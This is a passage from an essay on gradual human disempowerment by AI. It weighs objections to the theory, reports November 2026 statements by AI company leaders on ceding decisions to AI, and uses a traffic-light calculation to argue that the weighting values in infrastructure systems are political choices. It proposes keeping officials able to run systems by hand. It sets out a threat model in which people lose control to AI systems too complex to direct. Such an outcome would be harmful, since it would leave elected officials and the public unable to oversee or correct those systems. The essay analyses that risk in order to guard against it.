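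Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and have savings, and younger people expect to be old one day. So people can keep their influence without being economically useful. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everybody else, and that no state has yet had to honour its pension promises when it needed hardly anyone.

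Software cannot legally own a company, so the money saved by replacing workers goes to human shareholders. The more likely danger may therefore be that a small group of people gains enormous power. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility but think the shareholders might also come to rely on systems too fast and complicated for them to direct.

Slow adoption, by contrast, is hardly an objection, because forty years of sensible handovers would lead to the same loss of influence as four. Slowness helps only if people use the time to choose which decisions to keep.

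### Governing or completing a task

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic believe humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

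Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called government by AI a terrible idea, even if it made better decisions. He wrote that people have long defended autocracy as more efficient than democracy, and that the reply that legitimacy matters more applies equally to machines. He distinguished this from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He thought automation would save many lives, but could also destroy jobs or speed up AI development beyond anyone's control, and that people might prefer to do some things themselves. He added that his rivals sell similar products and differ mainly in their slogans.

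Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks to the New York Times. In February, he had told the paper that he favoured handing control to AI where lives and safety are at stake. On its own, that remark could apply to a power grid as well as to automatic braking, which works much better than a warning.

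The distinction is clear enough for one car. It gets harder to apply when the task is running a city's traffic lights. Suppose that during each cycle at a junction 60 people arrive in cars and 20 on foot. Under plan A, the people in cars wait 20 seconds each and the pedestrians 60. Under plan B, the people in cars wait 35 seconds and the pedestrians 20. The total waiting time is

A: 60 × 20 + 20 × 60 = 2,400 seconds

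B: 60 × 35 + 20 × 20 = 2,500 seconds

so a system that minimises waiting chooses A. If the city counts a pedestrian's second as worth 1.5 of a driver's, perhaps because pedestrians stand in the rain, A scores 3,000 and B scores 2,700, and the same system chooses B. Calculating the totals is a task. Choosing 1 or 1.5 is a political decision, and somebody makes it even if it's only a programmer who left the default setting alone. Electricity and water systems contain similar numbers, which determine whose supply fails first in a shortage.

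Amodei's line can therefore hold for infrastructure, but only if elected officials choose such numbers, publish them and can change them. It fails if the supplier keeps the numbers secret, or if the system learns them from data and nobody can state what they are, because a machine meant only to complete a task then also determines who waits.

Officials also have to be able to do without the system. After the sixth year, the town council may still have the legal right to switch off the water company's software, but doing so would cut off the water. Requiring the company to keep 25 trained operators, and to have them run the network by hand for a few days each year, would keep the choice open. It would also cost money every year, which voters would have to agree to pay.
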